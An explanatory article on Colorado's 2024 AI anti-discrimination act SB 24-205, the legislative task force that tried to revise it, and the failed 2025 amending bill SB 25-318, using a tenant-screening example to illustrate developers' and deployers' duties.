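# Colorado's AI Impact Task Force and the Failed 2025 Rewrite of SB 24-205

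## What did the 2024 law require, and why was it reopened at once?

SB 24-205 (the 2024 act) was a Colorado law against discrimination by artificial intelligence (AI) systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it on 17 May 2024, and its requirements were to take effect on 1 February 2026. Within a month of the signing, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the act's main Senate sponsor, Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, had publicly pledged to revise it. A legislative task force sought agreement on changes from August 2024 to January 2025. SB 25-318, a bill to amend and partly delay the act, was introduced on 28 April 2025 and died in committee on 5 May at its sponsor's request. The act never took effect. Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reported.

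### Who and what the act covered

The signed text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), divided responsibility between developers, who build or substantially modify an AI system, and deployers, who use a high-risk AI system. Either could be a person or a company, but had to do business in Colorado.

Suppose a software company sells landlords a tenant-screening tool that reads a rental application, a credit file and court eviction records, and returns a score with a recommendation to accept or decline. The software company is the developer. A Denver property manager with 200 employees that uses the tool to screen applicants is the deployer. The applicants are consumers, which the act defined as Colorado residents.

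The act classed an AI system as high-risk if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one. A consequential decision was one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether, or on what terms, a consumer received education, employment, financial or lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. The act defined a substantial factor as something generated by an AI system that helped in making the decision and could alter its outcome.

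That bar is low enough to cover tools that only advise a person. If a leasing agent reads a score and then makes up her own mind, the score has still assisted the decision and could have changed it. The act excluded systems intended for "a narrow procedural task", and systems that look for patterns in earlier decisions and are not meant to replace a finished human assessment without sufficient human review. It also excluded ordinary technologies, such as calculators, spreadsheets, databases and spam filters, unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. Insurers already subject to Colorado's own rules on discrimination in insurance counted as compliant, as did banks and credit unions that regulators examine under equivalent or stricter rules.

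The law targeted algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disfavors people because of a protected characteristic. Those characteristics included race, sex, age, disability, limited proficiency in English and reproductive health. Because the definition covered impact as well as treatment, an AI system could discriminate under the law even if no one intended it to.

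### The duties, from design to appeal

The law required developers and deployers, from 1 February 2026, to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. For developers, this duty covered only the intended and contracted uses of the system, so the software company would not have been liable under it if a landlord used the tenant score to hire janitors. Most of the other duties were ways to show reasonable care. If the attorney general sued, a developer or deployer that had met its listed duties would have had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, and the attorney general would have had to prove otherwise.

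Developers also had to document their systems for the deployers who used them. The software company would have had to give the property manager a statement of the tool's foreseeable uses and known harmful uses, summaries of the training data, a description of the tool's limitations and discrimination risks, and an explanation of how the company had tested it and how staff should monitor it. If the tool tended to match applicants with the eviction records of other people with the same name, the company would have disclosed that in these documents. The company also had to post a public summary of its high-risk systems and how it managed their risks. It could withhold trade secrets.

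SB 24-205 required the property manager, as a deployer, to have a risk management policy and program setting out the principles, processes and staff it would use to identify, document and mitigate discrimination risks. The program had to be reasonable given the deployer's size, the sensitivity of its data, and a recognized framework, such as the AI framework published by the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology.

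The deployer, or a contractor acting for it, then had to complete an impact assessment, using information the developer had to supply. The property manager would have recorded the tool's purpose, its input data and outputs, how well it performed, the foreseeable discrimination risks and what the firm had done about them. The deployer had to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification, and keep the records for at least three years after it stopped using the system. A separate annual review had to check that the tool was not causing algorithmic discrimination. The property manager would also have had to describe on its website the high-risk systems it used and the information it collected.

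Consumers would have encountered SB 24-205 mainly through notices. The act required deployers to tell consumers, before a decision was made, that a high-risk AI system was in use, what it was for and what was being decided. This notice had to be in plain language and include contact details. If the decision went against the consumer, the deployer had to give the principal reasons, including how and how much the system had contributed, what type of data it had processed and where the data came from.

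The property manager then had to let a rejected applicant correct wrong personal data, such as an eviction that belonged to someone with the same name, and appeal the decision, with human review where technically feasible. The deployer that had made the decision also heard the appeal. It could refuse an appeal only if one would not serve the consumer's own interest, for instance where delay might endanger a life.

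If the property manager found that the tool was unlawfully marking down applicants of one national origin, the law required it to notify the attorney general within 90 days of the discovery. If it sent the software company a credible report of the problem, the company had 90 days to disclose the risk to the attorney general and to every other known deployer of the tool. The law also let the attorney general demand developers' documentation and deployers' policies and assessments, and exempted those documents from public records requests.

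The law also required anyone offering consumers an AI system meant to interact with them, such as a chatbot on a rental website, to disclose that it was AI unless this would be obvious to a reasonable person. This duty applied whether or not the system was high-risk.

Small deployers got only a partial exemption, though people often describe it as a full one. A landlord with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees, for example, could skip the risk program, the impact assessment and the website statement, but only if it did not train the tool on its own data, kept to the uses the developer had disclosed, and made any comparable impact assessment from the developer available to consumers. Even a landlord with five employees still had to use reasonable care, provide notices and reasons, allow corrections and appeals, and report to the attorney general.

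Only the attorney general could enforce the act. A violation counted as an unfair trade practice, which carries civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation under Colorado's consumer protection statute. A rejected applicant could not sue under the act but could still sue under fair housing law, because the act left all existing claims intact. A business had an affirmative defense if it proved that it had found and fixed its own violation, through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and that it otherwise complied with a recognized risk framework. This defense was narrower than a true right to cure, which would have let a business avoid a penalty by fixing the violation.

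### In what sense it was the first

SB 24-205 was the first US law to impose broad obligations on developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems (Holland & Knight, 2026). The law firm Mayer Brown's *Colorado Governor Signs Comprehensive AI Bill* (2024) less exactly called Colorado "the first state to enact comprehensive AI legislation", and many others used much the same phrase. "Comprehensive" meant that one statute covered eight areas of life and bound both developers and deployers. Outside high-risk systems, the law required little beyond the chatbot disclosure. Utah had enacted a narrower AI statute two months earlier, mostly about disclosing the use of generative AI.

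According to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*, a report from a Colorado business news site, Rodriguez had worked with Connecticut state senator James Maroney on identical bills that other states could copy. As the Colorado bill neared its last votes, Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, said he would veto his state's version if it reached him, and that bill stalled. Rodriguez pressed on with the Colorado bill, although the Polis administration had asked him to turn it into a task force instead. It passed the Senate 28–7 and the House 41–22. In March 2025, Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed a similar bill in Virginia.

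### Signed with reservations

Industry had asked Polis to veto the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) complained that the legislature had rushed it through without analyzing what existing law already covered. The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, told the governor in a letter reported by The Colorado Sun (2024) that the bill's definition of AI could describe all software. It also said consumers would appeal any decision they disliked, because they had no way of knowing whether a refusal was due to discrimination. The Sun also reported criticism from Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit. He thought the enforcement provisions were very weak and the exemptions for small businesses and trade secrets too generous, but still considered the bill as good as he could hope for.

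Polis signed the bill "with reservations", which he explained in an attached statement to the legislature. His most basic objection was that laws against discrimination generally prohibit intentional conduct, whereas this one worked by "regulating the results of AI system use, regardless of intent", as quoted in Route Fifty's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* (2024). He asked legislators to reexamine the idea before 2026.

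The contrast is weaker than he made it sound. The US Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can challenge a housing policy under the federal Fair Housing Act for its discriminatory effect, without proof of intent, so a biased tenant score was already a legal risk for a landlord. The Colorado definition covered only *unlawful* treatment or impact, which suggests that legislators were relying on existing discrimination law more than extending it. The act did add a requirement to look for such effects in advance and document the search.

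Polis's other complaint was about that work. He described the act as a "complex compliance regime" with significant reporting requirements, and worried about its effect on an industry important to the state. He also disliked the prospect of a patchwork of state rules. *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank hostile to the act, quoted his call for federal legislation that would "limit and preempt varied compliance burdens" and said his statement read more like a veto notice.

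Polis signed the bill anyway because he judged its guardrails and long lead-in adequate. According to JD Supra's *Colorado’s First of its Kind Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that industry and other stakeholders "must" use the period before the start date to fine-tune the provisions. If Congress did not act, he wanted to sign an amending bill. He therefore understood revision to be part of the bargain on which the act became law. A week after he signed, in *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024), the American Financial Services Association and other trade groups wrote that most of their concerns were still unaddressed and endorsed his call to use the time for changes.

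### The pledge to revise

On 13 June 2024, Polis, who already had reservations about the new act, joined Weiser and Rodriguez in publishing an open letter to "innovators, consumers, and all those interested in the AI space". The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that the three conceded the act needed "additional clarity" and "improvements" and announced a process to revise it before February 2026. This process would run alongside the task force, which the Colorado General Assembly (2024) had created in a separate bill, HB 24-1468.

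The three men said they would narrow the definition of AI systems to the riskiest ones, aim regulation at developers and away from smaller companies that use AI inside software bought from others, and replace proactive disclosure with investigation by the attorney general after the fact. They also promised to look for other ways to welcome early-stage companies to the state, and said they were open to delaying the act so that it would match other states' laws.

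In the tenant-screening case, these proposals would have done much more than clarify the act. The signatories wanted to relieve companies like a small property manager using bought-in software, and the notices its applicants would have received were a form of proactive disclosure. Most strikingly, the signatories proposed "making clear" that a consumer's right of appeal meant a right to complain to the attorney general, although the act plainly provided for an appeal to the deployer with human review. A rejected applicant would have lost the chance to have someone at the property manager reconsider the decision.

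The signatories also probably did not agree on what was wrong with the act. Polis thought it too burdensome, while Weiser's office had testified that the bill had too few guardrails, according to The Sum & Substance. Rodriguez had written it, and by August 2024 he was defending it at a national conference of state legislators while agreeing to explore changes, according to Axios' *Colorado's AI bill in national spotlight* (2024). The letter committed them to a process and a direction, but it did not bind other legislators or change the statute, so businesses still had to plan for 1 February 2026.

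### The calendar

Only the legislature could change the law's text, and The Colorado Sun noted that the legislature would not meet again until January 2025 unless someone called a special session. Regular sessions last at most 120 days. The 2025 session ran from 8 January to 7 May, and any bill that had not passed both chambers by then failed. A bill needs at least three days to pass because each chamber must hold its two main votes on separate days.

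Most bills that fail do so earlier, in committee. Colorado's constitution entitles every bill to a committee vote, so a chair cannot block one by refusing to hold a vote. A committee can kill a bill for the session by voting to postpone it indefinitely, and a sponsor who has given up on a bill can ask for this. After 7 May 2025, amending the act before it applied would require either a special session or waiting for the regular session of January 2026, which opened less than three weeks before the February start date.

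## What did the task force agree on, and where did it stop?

With the legislature out of session until January 2025, the search for changes to the act fell to the 26-member Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force. Its members agreed on very little that a drafter could use. Their *Report and Recommendations* (2025) sorted proposed changes into four groups by how hard agreement would be, and recommended more talks. It proposed no bill text and did not recommend delaying the act.

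### Who created it and who sat on it

The legislature created the task force through HB 24-1468. The Senate passed the bill on 8 May 2024, according to Plural Policy's *HB 24-1468* (2024), a bill-tracking page. Polis signed it on 6 June. Some accounts credit the task force to him. Baker Donelson's *The Colorado AI Act Shuffle* (2025), a law firm's summary, says he "launched" it, and TSS Colorado's *Business leaders plead for changes in state's new AI law* says he put it together after signing the 2024 act with reservations. But the Senate passed HB 24-1468 nine days before he signed the 2024 act, so the task force cannot have been his response to that act.

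The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1468* (2024) rewrote the statute for an earlier task force on facial recognition, giving the group a new name, membership and subject. Legislative leaders appointed 18 of the 26 members, with the Senate president and the House speaker choosing seven each and the minority leaders two each. The governor appointed six, and the attorney general and the state's chief information officer, or their designees, held the other two seats. The confusion may come partly from a later 18-member group that Polis appointed in October 2025, as News From The States' *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law* (2026) recounts.

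Rodriguez chaired the task force, and Representative Brianna Titone, a Democrat and a sponsor of both bills, was vice chair. The minority leaders chose two other legislators, Senator Mark Baisley and Representative Ron Weinberg. Business and technology interests had nine seats, counting one for a privacy nonprofit whose members included developers and deployers. Their representatives included Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, Ruthie Barko of the trade association TechNet and Seth Sternberg, who runs the home-care company Honor.

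Consumer, civil rights and similar advocates, whom the task force called public interest groups, had five seats. They included Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, Anaya Robinson of the ACLU of Colorado and Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports. Academics and technical or legal specialists had three seats, and labor, schools and law enforcement had one each.

HB 24-1468 gave the task force a much broader job than revising the 2024 act. It also called for quantitative benchmarks to measure algorithmic discrimination, best practices for sharing data, and recommendations on facial recognition and biometric technology. The task force's report includes none of these and deals only with changes to the act.

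### Six meetings

The task force met on 29 August 2024 to settle its procedures, and on 16 September to hear about definitions of AI and about other states' laws. It heard from large technology companies, local founders and civil rights advocates on 21 October, and from state agencies on 13 November. The two sides presented their proposed amendments on 20 December. Only one meeting remained, on 31 January 2025, the day before the report was due. Several members, including Scherer, Gedye and Barko, also gave presentations, so the sessions were as much a negotiation between interested parties as an inquiry.

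The October meeting exposed a split within industry. The Colorado Sun reported that Microsoft and IBM broadly supported the act, while founders of local companies called it a threat to their existence. Sternberg said this was because big companies have "1,000 compliance people" and can absorb the cost. Rodriguez was losing patience with the requests for relief. He pointed out that the act already gave companies a rebuttable presumption, which he called "basically a get-out-of-jail-free card".

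By December, two opposing coalitions had formed. The Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce made up one. The other consisted of 13 labor, consumer, civil rights and privacy groups, including the Colorado AFL-CIO and Teamsters Local 455. Their joint letter asked legislators to keep the act's broad coverage, notices, impact assessments and human appeals, and to strengthen enforcement (Consumer Federation of America, 2024).

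The same groups attached a warning to their slides for the task force, the Public Interest Coalition's *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*. Labor and consumer groups had opposed the original bill, and many of the provisions industry now disliked were compromises that these groups disliked too. If industry reopened any of these compromises, the groups would push to change it in the opposite direction. This does much to explain why the task force found so few easy changes.

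### What seemed within reach

The easiest group held "a handful of relatively minor proposed changes" on which both the need and the general content seemed settled. The task force wanted legislators to adopt these unless someone raised a strong new objection, but its report did not name any of them. Baker Donelson gives clearer definitions and lighter documentation requirements as examples, but neither example comes from the report. The task force put developers' documentation in the next group and spread the disputed definitions across all three harder groups.

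In the next group, both sides accepted that a concern was valid but disagreed about the details of a fix. The task force gave four examples, the first of which was the definition of a consequential decision. Luke Swanson of Ibotta, a Denver shopping app, wondered whether cash rebates were a financial service. Liz Giorgi of Soona, which makes product images for online sellers, had asked three attorneys whether AI-enhanced photos of a health device counted as a health care service, and got three different answers. Scherer thought the act clearly did not cover Ibotta's discounts. Nobody was arguing that the act should regulate coupons, so a clearer definition looked achievable.

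Three industry associations, the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet, and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, offered narrower wording in *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024). It would have limited the law's coverage of housing to buying or renting a primary residence, and its coverage of employment to hiring, promotion, termination and pay. The law would still have covered tenant screening, but might well not have covered software that assigns shifts. The task force cautioned against excluding applications that significantly affect workers and consumers.

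The second example was the act's lists of exemptions. Industry wanted more exemptions, including one for every creditor subject to the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act. That would have removed nearly all lending from the act, which was written partly to cover loans. The public interest groups accepted exemptions for things outside the act's purpose, but thought many of the existing ones were vague or irrelevant to decision-making.

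The other two examples concerned paperwork. Industry wanted to cut the information developers must give deployers, partly to protect trade secrets. Jon Nordmark, whose company Iterate.ai supplies tools that customers use to build their own AI systems, said that to comply, the company would have to know everything those customers did. Industry also wanted impact assessments required no more than once a year, even after a substantial modification. The public interest groups wanted assessments to cover more, including whether a tool works and whether it might violate labor or privacy law.

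### Changes that depended on other changes

The third group contained proposals that one side might accept if it gained something elsewhere in the act. Three of the four examples were fairly technical:

- **Substantial modification.** Because such a change triggered a new impact assessment, the task force thought a dispute over the term might become irrelevant if assessments fell due at fixed intervals. This was optimistic, because the same term also determined when a company that altered someone else's system became a developer itself.
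- **Reports to the attorney general.** Industry wanted to hand over documents only when the attorney general had reasonable cause to suspect a violation, and to end mandatory self-reporting. Microsoft's Ryan Harkins feared unnecessary notices "flooding the AG's office". Other stakeholders' willingness to agree might depend on what companies had to tell consumers directly.
- **Risk management programs.** The task force suggested negotiating these together with impact assessments. Industry wanted adherence to a recognized risk framework to be enough.

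The fourth trade concerned the core of the act. It linked the definition of algorithmic discrimination, which determined what counted as harm, to the duty of care, which set out what companies had to do about it.

Industry associations proposed defining algorithmic discrimination as a violation of existing state or federal anti-discrimination law. They argued that this would keep the act consistent with those laws and avoid the "potentially vague" phrase "unlawful differential treatment or impact". The act already covered only unlawful treatment or impact, so the change would probably have mainly stopped the attorney general from arguing that a disparity was unlawful under this act when no other law forbade it.

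Industry also wanted a weaker duty. Developers would no longer have been responsible for reasonably foreseeable risks, only for known ones. A company that met the act's listed requirements would have automatically satisfied the duty. Under the existing act, it was only presumed to have done so, and the attorney general could rebut that presumption.

The public interest groups wanted to replace the duty of care with a ban on selling or using discriminatory AI systems. They argued that American law prohibits discrimination regardless of how much care the offender took. They thought the duty held AI to a laxer standard, even though a single biased system could violate the rights of thousands of people.

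Suppose the tenant-screening tool rejects applicants of one national origin at twice the rate of others, in violation of fair housing law. Under the ban, the property manager has broken the AI law even if every assessment is in order. Under industry's version, a manager whose assessments are in order has complied with the AI law, though the applicants could still sue under fair housing law. Public interest groups therefore have good reason to insist on a broad definition if industry's version is adopted. Companies have equally good reason to insist on a narrow one under a ban, because every outcome inside the definition becomes a violation.

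The task force listed the duty among the firm disagreements, so neither side could tell how much it would give up by conceding on the definition. That made it hard to reach a compromise such as pairing a narrow definition with a strict duty.

### The firm disagreements

On these issues the task force declared itself "unable to make substantive recommendations". Besides the duty of care, it listed six.

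Amazon's Simon Morrison objected that the definition of **"substantial factor"** covered decisions in which AI had played some role but not a major one. The associations had not settled on new wording by December, and their slides for the task force, *Proposals to Improve SB24-205* (Champoux, 2024), marked the issue as needing further review. The software trade group BSA did propose wording in its marked-up copy of the act, *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024). Under BSA's version, a factor would have to alter the outcome of a decision, whereas the act required only that it be capable of doing so.

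The public interest groups said a narrower test would "eviscerate" the law. If a leasing agent reads a tenant score and then rejects the applicant, only the property manager can know whether the score affected the decision. If the manager decides it did not, she can skip the notice, and the applicant never learns there was anything to challenge. The groups cited New York City's ordinance on AI in hiring, which applies only to tools that replace or dominate human judgment. A study found that employers had almost totally ignored the ordinance, but the groups also blamed weak enforcement, so the low compliance can't be attributed to the definition alone.

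**Small businesses.** Nordmark wanted to raise the 50-employee threshold for the act's partial exemption, and others wanted to extend the exemption to developers. The public interest groups replied that 50 was already far above the thresholds in other civil rights and consumer laws, and that no company should qualify if it used AI to make decisions about many people. Titone also thought impact mattered more than size, according to the newsletter Byte Back. Her example was Pied Piper, the fictional startup in the TV series *Silicon Valley*, which has few employees and millions of users. Another member suggested exempting nobody and scaling the requirements to company size.

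**Right to cure.** Industry asked that the attorney general notify a company of a violation and give it 90 days to fix the problem before suing. The associations said that earlier versions of the bill had included such a provision, and that it would encourage compliance without punishing companies that acted in good faith. The public interest groups thought the act's existing defense for companies that fix their own violations was already too generous. They wanted to limit it to inadvertent violations that affected fewer than 100 consumers and that the company could not have discovered through reasonable diligence.

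**Trade secrets.** Industry wanted to let companies withhold "other confidential or proprietary information" as well as trade secrets. The original bill had contained similar language, which the public interest groups considered unacceptable because a company could call almost anything confidential. The act's narrower exemption was the compromise, and if legislators reopened it, the groups would ask them to abolish it. At the January meeting, industry advocates warned that disclosure could help competitors and foreign adversaries, and pointed to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

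**Appeals.** TechNet's *AI Impact Task Force Presentation* (2024) called the consumer's right of appeal "untenable", and Barko told the task force how much labor it would take to handle every appeal. Sternberg added that employers who reject applicants without AI face no such appeals. Industry proposed, as in the June 2024 letter, that complaints go instead to the attorney general, who would look for patterns worth investigating. The public interest groups wanted to keep the human appeal and to strike the exception that let a company decide an appeal was not in the consumer's best interest.

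**Rulemaking and timing.** Industry wanted the attorney general's rules to implement the act without adding requirements, and argued that an open-ended power to add them would violate Colorado's constitution. The public interest groups wanted to keep the rulemaking power. Industry also asked to move the start date to 1 February 2027. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, separately asked the task force to include a delay in its forthcoming recommendations, in a letter titled *Implementation and potential modification of SB 24-205* (2025). The letter is dated 17 December 2025, but the year is evidently a slip for 2024, since the recommendations were still to come and the Colorado General Assembly filed the letter with the materials for the December 2024 meeting.

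The public interest groups expected enforcement by the attorney general alone to be too weak, so one of their largest demands was to let consumers and local district attorneys sue. The report does not mention this demand by name.

### From draft to final report

The task force agreed on less after its 31 January meeting than its draft report had suggested. The 30 January draft of the Colorado AI Impact Task Force's *Final Recommendations* (2025) listed trade secrets and the item on rulemaking and timing among the changes that seemed achievable with more time. After the meeting, both appeared under firm disagreement, which cut the first list from six items to four and lengthened the second from five to seven.

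The task force's position on timing matters most, because people later cited the task force in support of a delay. It had recorded only that its members disagreed about whether to postpone the act. TechFreedom's *Please Pause and Improve Colorado's AI Law (SB 24-205)* (2025), a letter to Polis and the legislature, said the task force's findings confirmed the need for a pause. The findings do support the letter's point that parts of the act needed clarifying. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado's AI Task Force Proposes Updates to State's AI Law* (2025) made a similar mistake when it listed a revised definition of "substantial factor" among the proposed updates.

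At the last meeting, Rodriguez assured members that talks would continue and that the legislature would eventually amend the act. Privacy Daily's *Colo. AI Task Force Seeks More Time on Thorny Issues* (2025) reported that Weiser had said his office would write its rules after legislators made any changes. A year before the act was to apply, businesses therefore had neither an amended text nor rules explaining the existing one.

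## What would SB 25-318 have changed?

Rodriguez and Titone introduced SB 25-318 (the 2025 bill) on 28 April 2025, nine days before the session ended. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-318* (2025) consists of 36 pages of amendments to the 2024 act. The amendments would have removed the act's general duty to prevent discrimination and relieved many companies of its compliance work, but they would also have required companies that use AI to tell consumers much more. Rodriguez distributed a replacement text at the 5 May hearing, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025), but the official fiscal analysis and the commentary from that spring describe the introduced version.

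### Discrimination redefined, duty of care repealed

Under the bill, using an AI system would have counted as algorithmic discrimination only if it broke another local, state or federal anti-discrimination law. Industry had proposed similar wording, but without local laws. Byte Back (2025) correctly called this definition narrower than the 2024 act's. For example, the act listed limited proficiency in English as a protected characteristic, but the bill would have covered it only where another law protected it.

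SB 25-318 would have kept the disparate impact standard, which prohibits discriminatory effects regardless of intent, wherever existing law recognizes it, as federal fair housing law does. The bill named six anti-discrimination statutes only as examples, so leaving fair housing law off the list did not exclude it. *Colorado Proposes Narrowing of Landmark AI Law* (2025), by the legislative tracking firm MultiState, therefore overstates the change when it says the bill would have removed the standard.

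The larger change would have been the repeal of the duty of care for both developers and deployers. The bill would also have repealed their duty to report discrimination to the attorney general. The same repeal would have ended developers' duty to warn every known deployer within 90 days, which the bill's official summary does not mention. A software company that found its tenant score marked down applicants of one national origin would still have had to describe known risks in its documentation, but would have had no deadline for alerting landlords already using the score.

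SB 25-318 would have removed the duty of care without replacing it. The legislature's nonpartisan Legislative Council Staff wrote in its fiscal note, *SB 25-318* (2025), that the bill "prohibits algorithmic discrimination", but no clause of the amended law would have done so. The closest requirements were the risk management program and an annual review to ensure that a system was not discriminating, and the bill limited both to fully automated decisions. A landlord whose tool violated fair housing law would have been liable under that law, but under the AI law only for failures in its notices, reviews or other required procedures.

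### Relief for developers

The bill would have exempted developers who offered their systems with open model weights, the numerical parameters that determine a model's output. Weights would have counted as open if anyone could copy, modify and use them for free and the developer explained them well enough for others to use.

From 2027, the bill would also have exempted developers who disclaimed use of their systems in consequential decisions. Developers would have had to state in their contracts and terms of service that the system was not designed for such decisions, that customers must not use it for them, and that any customer who did so was responsible for complying with the law. This would have helped toolmakers such as Nordmark's Iterate.ai. Developers could also have qualified by not promoting the system for consequential decisions. BCLP's *Proposed Amendments to the Colorado AI Act*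 (2025), a law firm's summary, treats the two conditions as cumulative. That was probably the intention, but the drafters joined them with "or". Under a literal reading, a company could have advertised its tool for screening tenants and still avoided the developer duties by including a disclaimer in the contract.

SB 25-318 would have kept companies that modify AI systems in the definition of a developer, but dropped the requirement that their changes be intentional and substantial. Any change to a system used in consequential decisions could therefore have made a company a developer. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, said incorrectly that only a system's original creator would still count as a developer.

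SB 25-318 would have exempted small, young developers from the testing documentation and public summary requirements. To qualify, a company would have needed less than $10 million from outside investors, annual revenue under $5 million and less than five years of operation. Its customers also could not have used its systems for more than 10,000 consequential decisions a year. That cap would have fallen to 5,000 and then 2,500 before the exemption ended in March 2030. The cap was partly in line with Titone's view that a company's impact matters more than its size.

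The bill would also have exempted developers whose scores were consumer reports under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, provided they followed that law. Many tenant-screening reports are consumer reports, so the software company in the running example might have had no developer duties, while the landlord would have kept its own.

The bill also narrowed the list of consequential decisions. It limited financial services to personal loans, consumer credit and ordinary banking, which would have settled whether Ibotta's cash rebates were covered. It limited housing to buying or renting a primary residence. It left employment as broad as before, although industry had wanted that narrowed too.

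### The "principal basis" test

Under the 2024 act, a deployer's duties applied whenever an AI output was a substantial factor in a decision. The bill kept that standard but limited some duties to systems that made the decision or were its "principal basis". An output was the principal basis if the deployer used it without meaningful human involvement. Involvement was meaningful only if a person gave "meaningful consideration" to the data the system used or produced and had the authority to change or influence the outcome.

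The test applied to the risk management program, impact assessments, the annual review, data correction, and appeals. It did not apply to consumer notices or the website statement. BCLP correctly says that it limited many of a deployer's duties. Zweifel-Keegan was mistaken in writing that it limited all of them, and MultiState was mistaken in writing that it narrowed what counted as a consequential decision.

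If a leasing agent read a tenant score, looked at the application behind it and was free to overrule the recommendation, the property manager would have owed the applicant notices but no appeal, and would not have had to assess the tool. If the agent simply approved whatever the tool recommended, all of those duties would have applied. The attorney general would have found this distinction hard to police because only the company knows how its staff use the scores, an objection public interest groups had also raised to a narrower "substantial factor". The notices would still have told applicants that AI was involved.

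### Fuller notices and stricter conditions

The notice before a decision would have had to name the system and its developer, and explain the roles of the system and any human in the decision. It would also have had to list the personal aspects the system evaluated, such as finances, reliability or movements, and explain how it evaluated them and why they were relevant. The bill would have required that people with disabilities be given enough information to tell whether they needed an accommodation and how to ask for one.

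After an adverse decision, the deployer would have had 30 days to send the consumer a single notice with the main reasons and the categories and sources of data that had counted against them. The bill defined "adverse" broadly enough to include an offer on materially worse terms than the best available to a substantial proportion of the deployer's other consumers. A tenant who got the apartment but had to pay double the usual deposit could therefore have been entitled to an explanation.

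The bill would have barred deployers from using a system for consequential decisions if they could not make these disclosures accurately. This may have been its strongest new rule. Vendors could still have withheld trade secrets, but if a vendor withheld so much that a landlord could not explain the system's score, the landlord would have had to stop using the system. This would have given vendors a commercial reason to disclose more.

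Under SB 25-318, impact assessments would also have covered deceptive trade practices, violations of labor and privacy law, the system's validity and reliability, and barriers for people who are pregnant, breastfeeding or disabled. The public interest groups had asked for much of this. The bill would also have repealed the requirement to do an extra assessment after a system was substantially modified, as industry wanted.

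The bill would also have restricted the act's defense for companies that fix their own violations. A company would have had to find the violation through adversarial testing or internal review, fix it within seven days, and have complied with the rest of the law throughout. It would also have had to show that the violation was inadvertent, did not result from negligence and affected fewer than 1,000 consumers. The bill required all of these conditions, although BCLP presents some of them as alternatives.

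SB 25-318 would have replaced several federal and health-care exemptions. The 2024 act exempted systems that an agency such as the Food and Drug Administration had approved, systems that met equivalent federal standards, most work under defense, commerce and NASA contracts, and certain AI recommendations that a health-care provider had to act on. The bill would instead have exempted systems necessary to comply with federal law and systems that a federal agency had specifically approved for making a consequential decision. Approval as a medical device might not have qualified a diagnostic tool for the second exemption.

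In the fiscal note, staff concluded that SB 25-318 would have saved $71,834 in the first budget year and $65,164 in the next by clarifying that the state's probation computer systems were not high-risk.

### A much smaller right of appeal

The 2024 act let consumers appeal almost any adverse decision involving a high-risk system. SB 25-318 would still have let them appeal to the deployer, with human review where technically feasible, but only if the decision was fully automated and rested on incorrect personal data or on unlawful information or inferences. It would also have excluded two kinds of decision altogether.

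A **competitive decision** was one in which accepting one person necessarily meant rejecting another. The bill's example was a job with no openings left, and an apartment already rented to another applicant would also qualify. A **time-limited decision** concerned a good, service or opportunity with an end date fixed before the decision process began, such as a scholarship that closes on 1 March.

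Together these exclusions would have removed most appeals over jobs and many over housing. A rental applicant rejected by an automated tool because of someone else's eviction could have appealed only if the apartment was still vacant and the landlord had not set a closing date for applications in advance. The right would have been more useful to borrowers, since a bank can usually approve one person's loan without refusing another's. The bill would have helped consumers in one way, by deleting the clause that let a company refuse an appeal as contrary to the consumer's own interest.

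### When the duties would have started

SB 25-318 would have delayed most of SB 24-205's duties from 1 February 2026 to 1 January 2027, but the ones consumers would have noticed most would have taken effect earlier. MultiState reported the 2027 date for the law as a whole.

| Start date | What would have begun |
|---|---|
| 1 May 2026 | Notices before and after decisions, correction of data, appeals |
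| 1 January 2027 | Developer documentation, risk programs, impact assessments, annual reviews, website statements, chatbot disclosure, all enforcement by the attorney general |

Zweifel-Keegan noticed the May date but described it as earlier than the one in the 2024 act, when it was three months later.

Under the staggered start, from May 2026 a landlord would have had to explain accurately how its screening tool worked, but the software company would not have had to supply documentation until January 2027. The attorney general could not have acted in those eight months, and the text did not make clear whether violations from that period could be pursued afterwards.

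### Size thresholds and hiring

The bill would have replaced the 50-employee limit on the small deployers' exemption with a limit of fewer than 500 full-time-equivalent employees worldwide from 1 January 2027, falling to fewer than 250 from 1 April 2028 and fewer than 100 from 1 April 2029. If an affiliated company supplied or paid for the system, the whole group's employees would have counted. Companies below the limit would still have had to give notices, although the news site HR Dive reported that the law would apply to companies with more than 100 employees by 2029.

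Companies below the limit could have skipped the risk program, the website statement, correction and appeals. The bill appears to remove impact assessments from the list of exemptions, although a cross-reference elsewhere still refers to an exemption for them. Under the more likely reading, small companies would have lost their existing exemption from impact assessments.

SB 25-318 would have given hiring a separate, more generous exemption schedule. A company that used AI solely to recruit or hire external candidates would have been exempt from all the deployer duties in that part of the law, including notices. The exemption would have covered companies of any size from 1 April 2026, then only those with fewer than 500 employees from 1 April 2027, fewer than 250 from 1 April 2029 and fewer than 15 from 1 April 2030.

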